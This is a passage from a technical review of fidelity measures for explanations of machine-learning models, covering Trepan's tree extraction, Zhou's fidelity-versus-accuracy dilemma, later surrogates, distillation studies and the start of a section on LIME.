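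These safeguards don't always keep the tests short. A typical tree for the protein-coding problem has only two tests, but one requires 11 of 13 conditions and the other requires 14 of 28, which few people could keep in mind. Each condition is that a particular three-letter DNA word is present or absent. The first test's conditions include the absence of TAA, TAG and TGA, which makes biological sense because these words mark the end of a protein.

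### Generating inputs for the network to label

Trepan could generate inputs by giving every possible value the same probability. Craven considered this reasonable for someone who wants equally high fidelity on all possible inputs. But he expected that a short tree often couldn't describe the whole network well, so he preferred to concentrate on the inputs that occur in practice.

Trepan therefore models the distribution of each feature in the training data separately. For a categorical feature, it uses the frequency of each category. For a continuous feature, it places a small bell curve over each training value and adds the curves. It then draws a value for each feature independently from that feature's model, subject to the tests that lead to the node.

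Craven gives an example of how Trepan generates an input that satisfies an M-of-N test. One feature, $x_1$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another, $x_2$, is true half the time. To reach a certain node, an input must have $x_1$ above 0.4 and either $x_1$ below 0.6 or $x_2$ true. Given that $x_1$ is above 0.4, the chance that it is below 0.6 is 1/3, and the chance that $x_2$ is true is 1/2. Trepan picks one of these two conditions to enforce with probability proportional to its chance, so it picks $x_1$ below 0.6 with probability 2/5 and $x_2$ true with probability 3/5. It then draws the input without enforcing the other condition.

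Craven writes that this procedure gives the joint distribution of the features under the constraints, but it doesn't quite do so. Of the inputs with $x_1$ above 0.4, two thirds satisfy at least one condition and one sixth satisfy both, so both should hold for a quarter of the inputs at the node. Trepan's procedure produces such inputs with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{5}$$

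or 40% of the time. The generated inputs therefore satisfy M-of-N tests too comfortably, and too few of them lie where a test only just succeeds. This is probably a smaller problem than drawing the features independently, which ignores any connection between them.

Trepan partly compensates by building a new model at a node when the training examples there differ significantly from those higher up the tree. If smokers tend to be older, for example, a test on smoking sends more of the older people down one branch, and separate models for the two branches reflect this age difference.

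### Fidelity on held-back cases

Craven measures fidelity on held-back examples because the estimate is unbiased and the cases come from the real distribution. The second reason is especially important for Trepan, which also estimates fidelity at every leaf, partly from inputs it generates itself. If those inputs are unrealistic, this estimate can be high even when the tree describes the network badly on real cases.

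The conference paper and the thesis both report fidelity on held-back data, but they use different settings. In the paper, Trepan considered at least 1,000 inputs before each split and could use up to 15 tests. The thesis raised these figures to 10,000 and 31, slightly widened the search for M-of-N conditions, and used the examples set aside to choose the final tree. It also added two problems, predicting stress in English words and diagnosing faults in telephone lines.

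| Problem | Fidelity, conference paper | Fidelity, thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Congressional voting | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| Stress in English words | – | 91.0% |
| Telephone faults | – | 89.3% |

In the voting problem, the network predicts the party of US House members from their votes. (The thesis gives 97.7% for this problem in a chapter summary, which doesn't match its results table.) Fidelity rose on all four shared problems. The networks had the same accuracy in both reports, so they were probably the same networks and the gain probably came from the extraction. But several settings changed at once, and we can't tell from the figures which of them mattered.

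Craven also ran Trepan on the networks with clustered weights that he had trained for his version of MofN. Trepan's fidelity was 91.7% on promoters, a statistically significant 2.4 points above MofN's, and 92.1% on English stress, 0.6 points above. With the same settings, its fidelity on the ordinary promoter networks had been lower, at 89.1%. The way a network is trained may therefore affect how well a tree can describe it, even when the extraction method does not use the weights.

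### Agreement from accuracy alone

Two accurate classifiers agree on many cases even if neither has anything to do with the other. If the network is right with probability $a$ and the tree with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, then in a two-class problem they agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. For heart disease, Craven and Shavlik's conference paper gives accuracies of 84.5% for the networks and 81.8% for the trees. Independent errors would produce agreement of $0.845 \times 0.818 + 0.155 \times 0.182$, or about 72%. The trees actually agreed with the networks on 94.1% of cases. For promoters, the corresponding figures are 81% and 85.7%, which are much closer.

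The same published figures reveal how many of the network's mistakes the trees repeated, the quantity that Towell and Shavlik reported separately in 1993. With two classes, the tree and the network disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Let $e_N$ and $e_T$ be their error rates and $s$ the share of cases that both get wrong. The rate of disagreement is then $e_N + e_T - 2s$, so

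$$s = \frac{e_N + e_T - (1 - \text{fidelity})}{2}$$

For heart disease, $s$ is $(0.155 + 0.182 - 0.059)/2 = 0.139$. The networks were wrong on 15.5% of cases, so the trees repeated about 90% of their mistakes. All four problems in the conference paper have two classes:

| Problem | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity if errors were independent | Network's mistakes that the tree repeats |
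|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 72% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 81% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 87% | 58% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84% | 83% |

Fidelity differs by less than two points between protein coding and heart disease, but the last column shows that the heart trees are far better at indicating when the network fails. On promoters, the trees match the correct answers more often than they match the networks. The correct answers agree with the promoter networks on 90.6% of cases, which is more often than the trees do, and the same is true of protein coding. With the thesis settings, the trees did better on the promoter networks' mistakes, with the last column's calculation giving 59% instead of 40%.

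Some patients are hard to diagnose by any method, so a shared mistake doesn't prove that the tree has captured something specific to the network. The natural control would be a decision tree trained on the correct answers, without reference to the network. Craven and Shavlik trained such trees with two programs, C4.5 and ID2-of-3, but reported only their accuracy and size, not how often they agreed with the networks.

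Accuracy does, however, limit how often the conventional trees could have agreed with the networks, because two classifiers must disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ. For heart disease, the C4.5 trees were right on 71.0% of cases and the networks on 84.5%, so they could agree on at most 86.5%. The maximum for ID2-of-3, which also uses M-of-N tests, is 90.1%. Trepan's trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of cases, more than either kind of conventional tree could have. For promoters, the limits are 93.8% and 92.9%, well above Trepan's 85.7%, so the conventional trees might have agreed with the networks as often as Trepan's did, or more often.

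### Fidelity against size

Craven plotted fidelity on held-back cases after each new test was added to the tree, up to 31 tests. Fidelity kept rising as the tree grew on English stress, but larger trees brought little improvement on promoters and telephone faults. Craven thinks the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of their 57 inputs, which a small tree cannot imitate. A fidelity figure is therefore incomplete without the size of the tree, and the full curve shows whether a larger tree would have had higher fidelity.

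The curves also depend on how one measures size. In most domains, trees with M-of-N tests had higher fidelity than trees with single-feature tests and the same number of nodes. For promoters, one M-of-N test did better than much larger trees with single-feature tests. But Craven points out that a node can contain a long list of conditions, so counting nodes favours M-of-N trees. The promoter trees in his main experiment averaged 11.7 tests and 105.5 feature references, while the C4.5 trees had 7 of each.

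Trepan adds each new test where the tree and the network disagree most, but this rule for choosing the next leaf made little difference to fidelity. Craven compared Trepan with a version that grew the tree one level at a time, and the two fidelity curves were close in all six domains. The rule's main benefit was finer control over the size of the tree.

Craven also looked for a formal way to say what a good result would be at a given size. He took it from agnostic learning, a branch of learning theory that doesn't assume the available descriptions can express the truth exactly. Let $H$ be the set of trees small enough to read, and let the error of a tree be its probability of disagreeing with the network on a case from the real distribution. An algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, it returns a tree $h$ for which

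$$\text{error}(h) - \inf_{g \in H} \text{error}(g) \leq \varepsilon$$

In words, the tree should be nearly as faithful to the network as the best tree of that size. A percentage alone cannot show whether fidelity is low because no small tree describes the network well or because the algorithm failed to find one that does. This criterion separates the two cases.

Trepan has no such guarantee. The T2 algorithm has one, but only for trees with two levels of single-feature tests, and the computation needed to extend T2 to deeper trees grows exponentially with depth. The guarantee also requires enough examples from the real distribution. These examples don't need correct labels, since the network's outputs can serve as labels, but generated inputs can't replace them.

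### Changing the inputs that Trepan queries

Craven tested how the sampling distribution affected fidelity by changing how Trepan obtained its inputs, while still measuring fidelity on held-back cases. In one version, every possible value was equally likely. Fidelity was considerably worse on three of the six problems: heart disease, English stress and telephone faults. The drop was largest for telephone faults, where Trepan used its tests on regions that contained hardly any real cases.

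The held-out test cases were real, so they favoured a tree built from realistic inputs. Craven didn't measure fidelity on evenly spread inputs, which might have reversed the ranking.

Another version used no generated inputs, only the training examples with the network's labels. Fidelity was clearly lower for heart disease, promoters and English stress. For heart disease and promoters, adding more tests often reduced fidelity further, presumably because tests deep in the tree were chosen from few examples and fit chance patterns in the data. Fidelity changed little for voting or for protein coding, which already had 20,000 examples.

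On telephone faults, leaving out the generated inputs raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven attributes this to dependencies between the features, which Trepan ignores when it draws them independently. For example, if two features always have the same value and are each true in half of the real cases, drawing them separately will make them conflict in half of the generated cases. The network still classifies these impossible cases, but it was not trained on any like them. The more tests the tree uses to reproduce those answers, the fewer it has left for real cases.

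In the telephone results, real examples alone gave the highest fidelity, followed by inputs drawn from a separate model of each feature, and then evenly spread inputs. But heart disease and promoters, with only a few hundred examples each, benefited from additional inputs even though these were imperfect. Generating inputs provides more data but makes it less realistic, and whether this helps depends on how many real examples there are and how strongly the features depend on one another. The same trade-off applies to LIME, which samples around a single input.

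Trepan builds separate models at different nodes to handle dependence between features, but this made almost no difference in any of the six domains. Craven suggested using a model that represents known dependencies explicitly, such as a Bayesian network. In some fields, it is easier to query the network with real, unlabelled examples. Molecular biologists, for instance, have many DNA sequences of unknown function, which the network can label.

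### An exchange-rate network

Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained a network to predict the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark, and wanted to understand it. The network predicted the size of the next day's change, but Craven used Trepan only to describe whether the predicted change was up or down. The test set was the last 216 trading days of a series that ended in January 1994.

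Fidelity reached nearly 80% after the first test in the tree and then stayed there. Craven called this disappointing, and it is low compared with 96% for heart disease. But exchange rates are hard to predict, and the network was right on 61.6% of days and the tree on 60.6%. Fidelity of 80% is well above the roughly 52% agreement they would have if their errors were unrelated. It also means that the tree repeats about three quarters of the network's mistakes. The promoter trees in the conference paper had higher fidelity but repeated only 40% of the network's mistakes.

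Craven then compared the profits from trading on each model's predictions, assuming that a trader committed the full position every day and paid a small charge for changing direction. The tree's profit curve followed the network's closely throughout the period. The most profitable conventional tree finished about ten percentage points behind, and its curve followed the network's much less closely. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a journal article on the same application, describes the extracted tree as equal to the network in predictive accuracy. The difference of one percentage point is two days in this test set.

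Craven's explanation is that many of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a small change turns "up" into "down". A tree cannot reproduce every such change. He thinks the tree described the large predicted movements well and lost fidelity on the small ones.

This is plausible, but the profit curves are only indirect evidence for it. They weight each day by the actual change in the exchange rate, not the change the network predicted. The tree and the network gave different predictions on about 43 of the 216 days, and their curves could have stayed close because gains and losses on those days happened to cancel. Calculating fidelity separately for large and small predictions would be a better check, and it requires only the network's own outputs.

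### An elevator controller

Craven did this kind of check on a network that Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained to control four elevators in a simulated ten-floor building. For each decision, the network estimated the long-run values of stopping at the next floor and of continuing, and chose the action with the higher value. Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours with passengers travelling only down, and used the resulting 16,623 decisions to extract a tree with only four tests.

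He then measured fidelity under three patterns of traffic:

| Traffic | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Down only, as in the data used for extraction | 89.4% |
| Down and up | 90.8% |
| Down, with twice as much up traffic | 91.9% |

Fidelity rose slightly when the traffic changed, even though the tree had been fitted to one set of conditions. The first test in the tree may explain why. If an elevator is heading up to floors two through seven, the tree's decision is always to continue. More upward traffic would send more cases to that leaf, and if the network nearly always continues in those cases too, agreement would rise without the tree describing the harder decisions any better. Craven doesn't report how often the network chose each action under the three traffic patterns, so we can't calculate the agreement expected by chance.

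For a random sample of decisions under downward traffic, he plotted the network's value for stopping against its value for continuing. Most of the points where the tree and the network disagreed lay close to the line where the two values are equal. Where the network's values clearly favored one action, the tree almost always chose it too. Ordinary fidelity counts a disagreement over two nearly equal actions as heavily as a disagreement about a clear-cut case.

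Craven suggested adding a third class, "either", to "stop" and "continue". The tree would then show where the network rates the two actions about equally, instead of having to predict which one it rates higher. But someone has to decide how close the two values must be to count as "either", and a loose cutoff would raise fidelity by making the description less specific.

The elevator test also doesn't show how well the tree would control the elevators itself. All three test sets consist of situations that arose while the network was in control. A controller that stops at different floors soon faces different situations, and the tree's agreement with the network might be lower there. Craven reports no waiting times for elevators controlled by the tree, so it is unknown whether disagreements that were minor according to the network's outputs would have mattered to passengers.

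## Fidelity against accuracy: Zhou's dilemma and later global surrogates

In 2003 Zhou and two colleagues published an extraction algorithm with two configurations. One produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other produced rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. Both qualities were desirable under the prevailing criteria, which gave no way to choose between the configurations. Zhou returned to the problem in his 2004 critique and concluded that researchers had confused two different goals.

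### Two goals for extracted rules

Zhou's argument depends on the cases that the network gets wrong. In such a case, the rules lose accuracy if they give the network's answer and lose fidelity if they give the correct one. In a two-class problem, these are the only options. With more classes, the rules can also give a different wrong answer, which lowers both accuracy and fidelity.

Zhou resolves the dilemma by asking what people want the rules for. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, they want an accurate, readable model to make the predictions in place of the network. The network is only a means of getting that model, so the rules don't need to copy its mistakes, and Zhou drops fidelity from the criteria. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, people want to understand a network that will stay in use, so he drops accuracy. Rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable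 here, because on some inputs they don't show what the network does. Zhou considered better rules the principal goal and understanding the network a secondary one, while later work on explanation mostly has the opposite priority.

Training a tree to imitate the network can still help when the goal is accuracy rather than fidelity. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, explain that a well-trained network may have smoothed out irregularities in the data, so a tree trained on the network's predictions can be more accurate than one trained on the original labels.

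### How large the conflict can be

Wherever rules and a network agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can make one more accurate than the other. Let $g$ be the share of inputs on which only the rules are right, and $l$ the share on which only the network is right. Then, writing $R$ for the rules and $N$ for the network,

$$\text{accuracy}_R - \text{accuracy}_N = g - l, \qquad g + l \leq 1 - \text{fidelity}$$

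and the two accuracies differ by at most $1 - \text{fidelity}$. If the network's accuracy is 90% and fidelity is 95%, the rules' accuracy lies between 85% and 95%. It reaches 95% only if every disagreement falls on one of the network's mistakes.

The network's error rate limits how far accuracy and fidelity can conflict. Perfectly accurate rules would disagree with this network only on the 10% of inputs it gets wrong, so their fidelity would still be 90%. Rules simple enough to read seldom reach the point where raising one measure means lowering the other, because they also fail on inputs that the network gets right. Correcting those failures raises both.

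With two classes, $g + l$ equals $1 - \text{fidelity}$, so three published figures are enough to calculate both shares. Johansson and colleagues trained networks on 25 two-class data sets and extracted decision trees by training them on the networks' answers. Their results give:

| Data | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Only the network is right | Only the tree is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
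| Mean of all 25 | 80.6% | 77.9% | 88.3% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 98.1% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Liver disorders | 68.6% | 61.0% | 77.2% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Software data (kc2) | 79.3% | 79.7% | 94.2% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

In about 60% of the disagreements, on average, the network was right and the tree was wrong, so following the network would have improved both the tree's fidelity and its accuracy. The networks were wrong on 19.4% of all cases, made up of 14.9% where the trees repeated the mistake and 4.5% where they gave the correct answer. The trees were more accurate than the networks on six of the data sets, but never by more than 0.8 points. For trees like these, Zhou's dilemma was a smaller problem than the failure to reproduce the network's correct answers. The kc2 data set is closer to the case Zhou had in mind, because more than half of the disagreements there were on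 cases the network got wrong.

This arithmetic is also a reason to publish accuracy when fidelity is the goal. Zhou's distinction determines which figure to optimize, but readers need the rules' fidelity, the rules' accuracy and the network's accuracy to tell whether the rules disagree with the network where it is right or where it is wrong.

### Surrogates for agents

The bound assumes that the rules and the network receive the same inputs. That assumption fails when each controls a system, as in the elevator experiment, because each controller's actions affect its later inputs. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that this makes Zhou's distinction more important. He cites an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained decision trees to imitate car-driving programs. The largest trees matched the programs on more than 99.9%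 of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

A small rate of disagreement can add up over a long drive. If a tree has a one-in-a-thousand chance of departing from the original program at each decision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one departure in a thousand decisions is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. After a departure, the tree may be in a situation that the program would never have reached and that the tree's training examples didn't cover.

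Bewley separates three kinds of fidelity, which measure agreement on the situations the original program meets, on those the surrogate meets when it is in control, and on those someone has picked out as important. For understanding the program, he takes the first as the default, and Craven used it for the elevators. He also thinks nobody should judge such a surrogate by putting it in control, which he compares to fielding sports-analytics software in a soccer match. On that view, Craven didn't need to know how long passengers would wait with the tree in control, though someone who wanted to replace the network with the tree would.

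### Trees and rule sets since 2017

The modern literature defines fidelity almost as the 1990s work did. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes it as a model's ability to imitate a black box, measured by accuracy, F1 or a similar score, with the black box as the "oracle", Craven's term. Modern surrogates also look similar to those of the 1990s.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes an algorithm that extracts a decision tree much as Trepan does. It estimates the distribution of the inputs, then grows the tree from a single leaf by repeated splitting. Before each split, it draws new inputs that satisfy the tests leading to the leaf and labels them with the black box. It differs from Trepan in how it draws the inputs and chooses which leaf to split.

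It models the inputs as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Features are independent within a cluster but not across the whole mixture, so one cluster can represent older smokers and another younger non-smokers. Trepan lost fidelity on the telephone data because it drew each feature separately. A mixture could reduce that problem, but Bastani and colleagues didn't test it on those data.

To pick a leaf, the algorithm looks for the split that most reduces a measure of mixed answers. For a region $C$ of the inputs, the measure is

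$$H(C) = \Bigl(1 - \sum_y \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid C\right]^2\Bigr) \Pr[C]$$

where $f$ is the black box. Suppose 20% of inputs reach a leaf and the black box divides them evenly between two classes. Then $H$ is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. If a test divides the leaf into equal halves, with 90% of one class in one half and 90% of the other class in the other, each half has $H = 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.018$, and the gain is 0.064. Trepan's score measured how much disagreement a leaf contained, even if no test could remove it. The gain measures what the best available test would achieve.

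Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, their tree converges to the one the same procedure would build from unlimited samples. This guarantees stability but not fidelity, since the unlimited-sample tree may itself describe the black box badly. It also falls short of Craven's standard, which compares a tree with the best one of its size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests a more direct route, which is to run existing solvers for optimal trees with the black box's outputs in place of the correct labels.

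For two-class problems, they score fidelity by F1, treating the black box's answers as the truth. F1 is twice the number of inputs that both models label positive, divided by the total number of positive labels from the two models. On Craven's five-input unit, "never fires" scores 0, while "fires when $x_1$ is true" and his three-condition rule both score 0.67. F1 therefore gives a low score to a constant guess that would score well on plain agreement, provided that the rare class is the positive class. If "does not fire" were the positive class, "never fires" would score 0.86.

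Their trees beat CART, a standard tree-learning program, on all 12 benchmark comparisons. Among those scored by F1, the smallest margin was 0.970 to 0.967, for a forest trained on skin disease data, and the largest was 0.900 to 0.818, for one trained on prostate cancer data. They also asked whether conclusions readers draw from a surrogate hold for the black box. The tree gave the same answer as the black box on all four questions about a diabetes model, and a rule list did on three. The test addresses something close to what a user of the explanation wants to know, though four questions are very few.

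Another of their examples shows why someone studying a black box should want a surrogate that reproduces its flaws. They extracted a tree from a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The right action shouldn't depend on the cart's position, but the tree's tests showed that the program's actions did. Someone checking the program needs to see that dependence, even though someone extracting a better controller would want to remove it.

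In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017) produce rule sets with two levels. An outer condition defines a region, such as patients over 50, and inner rules describe how the black box behaves there. The method maximizes a weighted sum that rewards low disagreement with the black box, high coverage, few conditions, little overlap between rules, and little reuse of features between the two levels. It also caps the number of rules, their length and the number of regions.

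They have to reward coverage because they measure disagreement by counting, for each rule, the inputs that satisfy it but that the black box labels differently. A rule set that applied to no inputs would have no disagreement.

Using only five regions, their rules agreed with a five-layer network's diagnoses of depression about 85% of the time on records of about 33,000 people. The paper doesn't give the share of people whom the network labelled depressed, so we can't tell how much better this is than always guessing the same label. In a user study, participants answered 94.5% of questions correctly with these rules and 84% to 89% with two other kinds. But to answer the sample question, participants only had to work out what follows from the rules, which they could do perfectly and still be wrong about the network wherever it differs from the rules.

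Neither of these 2017 papers cites the 1990s work on extracting rules from neural networks. Bastani and colleagues do cite a 1996 report by Leo Breiman and Nong Shang on "born again trees", which are also trained on another model's outputs.

### Can anyone trust a surrogate that is 90% faithful?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects surrogates for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. She writes that explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Even a surrogate with 90% fidelity misdescribes the black box in one case out of ten. She argues that people can't rely on explanations that are wrong this often, and so can't trust the black box either.

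The last step is the weakest. The evidence that a black box predicts well comes from comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and a poor surrogate neither adds to that evidence nor weakens it. Users can also often catch the 10% of cases where the two models disagree, because anyone who can run both on a patient can ignore the surrogate's explanation when the answers differ. Some patients then get no explanation, and they may be the unusual ones for whom a doctor most wanted it.

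The errors are also unevenly spread, and Johansson and colleagues show how to identify where they are likely. Each leaf of an extracted tree has its own fidelity estimate, calculated from the training cases that reach it. *ReasonX* (2026) uses leaf fidelity in this way, as a confidence value. Uncorrected estimates are too high by an average of six percentage points across the 25 data sets.

To correct them, Johansson and colleagues hold back a third of the training data and use Venn-Abers calibration, which learns from the held-back cases how often the network predicts a class when the tree gives that class a certain score. For a new case, the method treats the network's answer as unknown and fits the correction twice, once for each of the two possible classes. The two results form an interval, which is wide when few similar cases are available.

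The average interval ran from 86.5% to 90.5%, and the trees' actual fidelity was 88.2%. On every data set, the actual figure fell within the average interval. Calibration left fidelity almost unchanged, but readers could see which leaves to rely on. In a tree extracted from a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme, one leaf had an interval of 96% to 100% and another 45% to 66%. The paper goes too far when it claims that a user would know exactly how good the approximation is for every instance. An interval describes a group of cases with similar scores, and it is reliable only if new cases resemble the held-back ones.

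Some explanations reproduce their model exactly, so it is also not strictly true that explanations must be wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2020 method by Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer that converts any random forest or boosted ensemble into a single decision tree with the same output on every input. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a neural network into a list of rules with 100% fidelity, so the rules are exactly as accurate as the network and make the same mistakes. Both methods are counterexamples to the claim in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) that extraction after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap".

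However, exact descriptions can be very long. *NN2Rules* also offers a shorter list that omits some rules and has lower fidelity. A weaker form of Rudin's claim still holds: an explanation of a complicated model that is short enough to read will usually be wrong somewhere.

### The right answer from the wrong features

Rudin has a better objection, which applies even to a surrogate with very high fidelity. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce predictions that COMPAS had based on age and criminal history alone. Rudin doesn't claim that COMPAS ignores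 race, only that ProPublica's model couldn't show that it uses race. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

Calibration doesn't address this problem because it concerns outputs, but testing on different inputs might. Suppose a black box ignores group membership, while a surrogate predicts arrest for everyone in one of two groups and for nobody in the other. If the two agree on 90% of real cases, switching everyone's group reverses all the surrogate's predictions but leaves the black box's unchanged, so agreement falls to 10%. The surrogate is faithful on real cases but badly unfaithful about what would happen if only the group changed. This test requires querying the black box, which outsiders can't freely do when the program is proprietary. It also uses some unrealistic inputs, which Craven had good reasons to avoid when he measured ordinary fidelity.

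Researchers with access to a model's internals can apply stricter tests. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines large pretrained models that predict from tables, and sets four conditions for calling a simple rule a faithful surrogate. The rule must track the model's graded outputs as well as its final choices, come within three percentage points of the model's accuracy, and reach a kappa of at least 0.8. It must also keep matching the model after the researchers disable the parts that the rule doesn't mention. A rule that merely correlates with the model's behaviour can meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth.

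Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. She reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, and she sees little difference between simple and complex methods on most data with meaningful features. Zhou would presumably agree where that holds, since he advised against neural networks when another method is more accurate. Neither argument helps someone who has to examine a black box already in use.

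### Students that disagree with their teachers

A surrogate can have low fidelity because it is too simple. Experiments on knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher), can rule out this explanation. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible. They measured fidelity as the share of test inputs on which both networks predicted the same class.

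With a small network that recognized handwritten digits and plenty of examples, agreement between teacher and student passed 99%. With a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%. On ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, the teacher was right 74.8% of the time and the student 75.3%, but they agreed on only 85.5% of images.

The students were often more accurate than the teachers, and Stanton and colleagues point out that this can happen only if the imitation fails. Zhou made the same argument, though they don't cite him. Their experiment on film reviews has two classes, so the earlier arithmetic applies. The teacher's accuracy was 79.4%, the student's was 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5% of reviews. Although their accuracy differed by only one point, they gave different answers on 13.5% of reviews. The student was right and the teacher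 wrong on about 7% of all reviews, and the reverse was true on about 6%.

When the teacher was a group of networks whose combined predictions were more accurate than the student's, higher fidelity tended to make the student more accurate. Based on the formula for $g$ and $l$, this may be because more of the disagreements are the student's errors than the teacher's when the teacher is clearly better.

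Fidelity was low mainly because training didn't find weights that made the student match the teacher. In one experiment, the student matched the teacher on only 79% of the training images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues started the student close enough to the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Craven's criterion distinguishes a description that can't fit from a search that fails to find one that does, and in this case the search plainly failed.

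Stanton and colleagues also introduced a control for agreement that comes from accuracy alone, which the Trepan experiments lacked. A model with 75% accuracy must agree with one of 95% accuracy on at least 70% of cases, while one with 55% accuracy can agree with it on at most 60%. They trained another student in the same way from a separate teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the original teacher's own student did, so most of that agreement evidently came from learning the same task. The same control would work for extracted rules, by extracting a tree from a second network trained on the same data and measuring how well it describes the first network.

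Later distillation studies disagree on whether fidelity improves accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that students trained on small data sets gain more accuracy when they agree more with their teachers, though agreement never reaches 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between fidelity and accuracy for language models, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems. This disagreement matters to somebody who wants an accurate student, but somebody who wants to learn about the teacher needs fidelity whether or not it improves accuracy.

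### What rule-extraction papers report now

Several papers from 2026 report fidelity in the old sense, often with the number of rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from models that classify items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On the Cora data set, its 77 rules have a fidelity of 90.7%, compared with 78.6% for 318 rules from an earlier method. On PubMed, 31 rules reach 99.9%. The paper also reports the model's accuracy, so readers can see how good the model itself is.

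*J-Miner* (2026) applies the measure to language models trained as text classifiers. On held-out texts, its rules reach at least 90% fidelity with 16 features for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, but need 32 features to reach that level for film reviews. Like Craven's curves, these results show how much fidelity a longer description adds.

Other papers still confuse fidelity with accuracy. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) infers high fidelity from its rules being nearly as accurate as the networks, but similar accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. If a network is 95% accurate and the rules are 94% accurate, they may agree on anywhere from 89% to 99% of cases. *Bern2Edge* (2026) does report fidelity, at 91.8% for one rule set, but it also compares the rules' accuracy on the cases they cover with the network's accuracy on all cases. The covered cases may be easier, so a fair comparison would measure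 both accuracies on those cases.

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, come closest to the confusion that Zhou described. To make neural networks explainable, they evolve rule sets by selecting those that best match a network's answers. Yet their results tables report the number of conditions and accuracy against the correct labels, but not fidelity.

The method does well if the goal is to get better rules. Rules evolved from the network's answers were more accurate than rules evolved from the original labels in 15 of 18 comparisons. They were also more accurate than the network itself in seven of nine tests on unusual cases that the researchers had kept out of its training.

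That last result is a warning if the goal is to understand the network. In one breast cancer experiment, the network was right on all the ordinary test cases and the rules were right on 94.7%, so fidelity there was also 94.7%. On the unusual cases, the network's accuracy fell to 75.9%, while the rules' accuracy was 90.9%. By the bound, fidelity was at most 85%, and in at least 15% of these cases the rules were right and the network was wrong. A doctor who read the rules to learn how the network treats unusual patients would overestimate its accuracy.

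## Explaining one prediction: LIME, SHAP and Anchors

A surrogate short enough to read will usually misdescribe a complicated model somewhere, but many people only need an explanation of one decision. A doctor checking why a program diagnosed flu in one patient doesn't need rules for other patients. LIME, published in 2016, fits a surrogate that is meant to be faithful only near a single input. SHAP and Anchors followed within two years. All three methods require a choice of which other inputs to consider, and any claim of fidelity depends on that choice.

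### LIME's weighted loss

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It cites the Trepan paper as an example of approximating a black box globally, an approach that makes it hard to stay faithful to the model near each individual input. A feature can matter a great deal to a model overall and not at all in a particular case, or the reverse.

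LIME first breaks the input into components that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of a picture. It then makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random set of components removed, and runs the black box on every copy. The number of removed components is random too, so some copies are nearly complete and others nearly empty. Finally, LIME fits a short linear model to the results. The explanation of an input $x$ is

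$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $G$ is the set of permitted explanations and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For texts, the penalty is zero up to a chosen number of words and infinite beyond it. The other term measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

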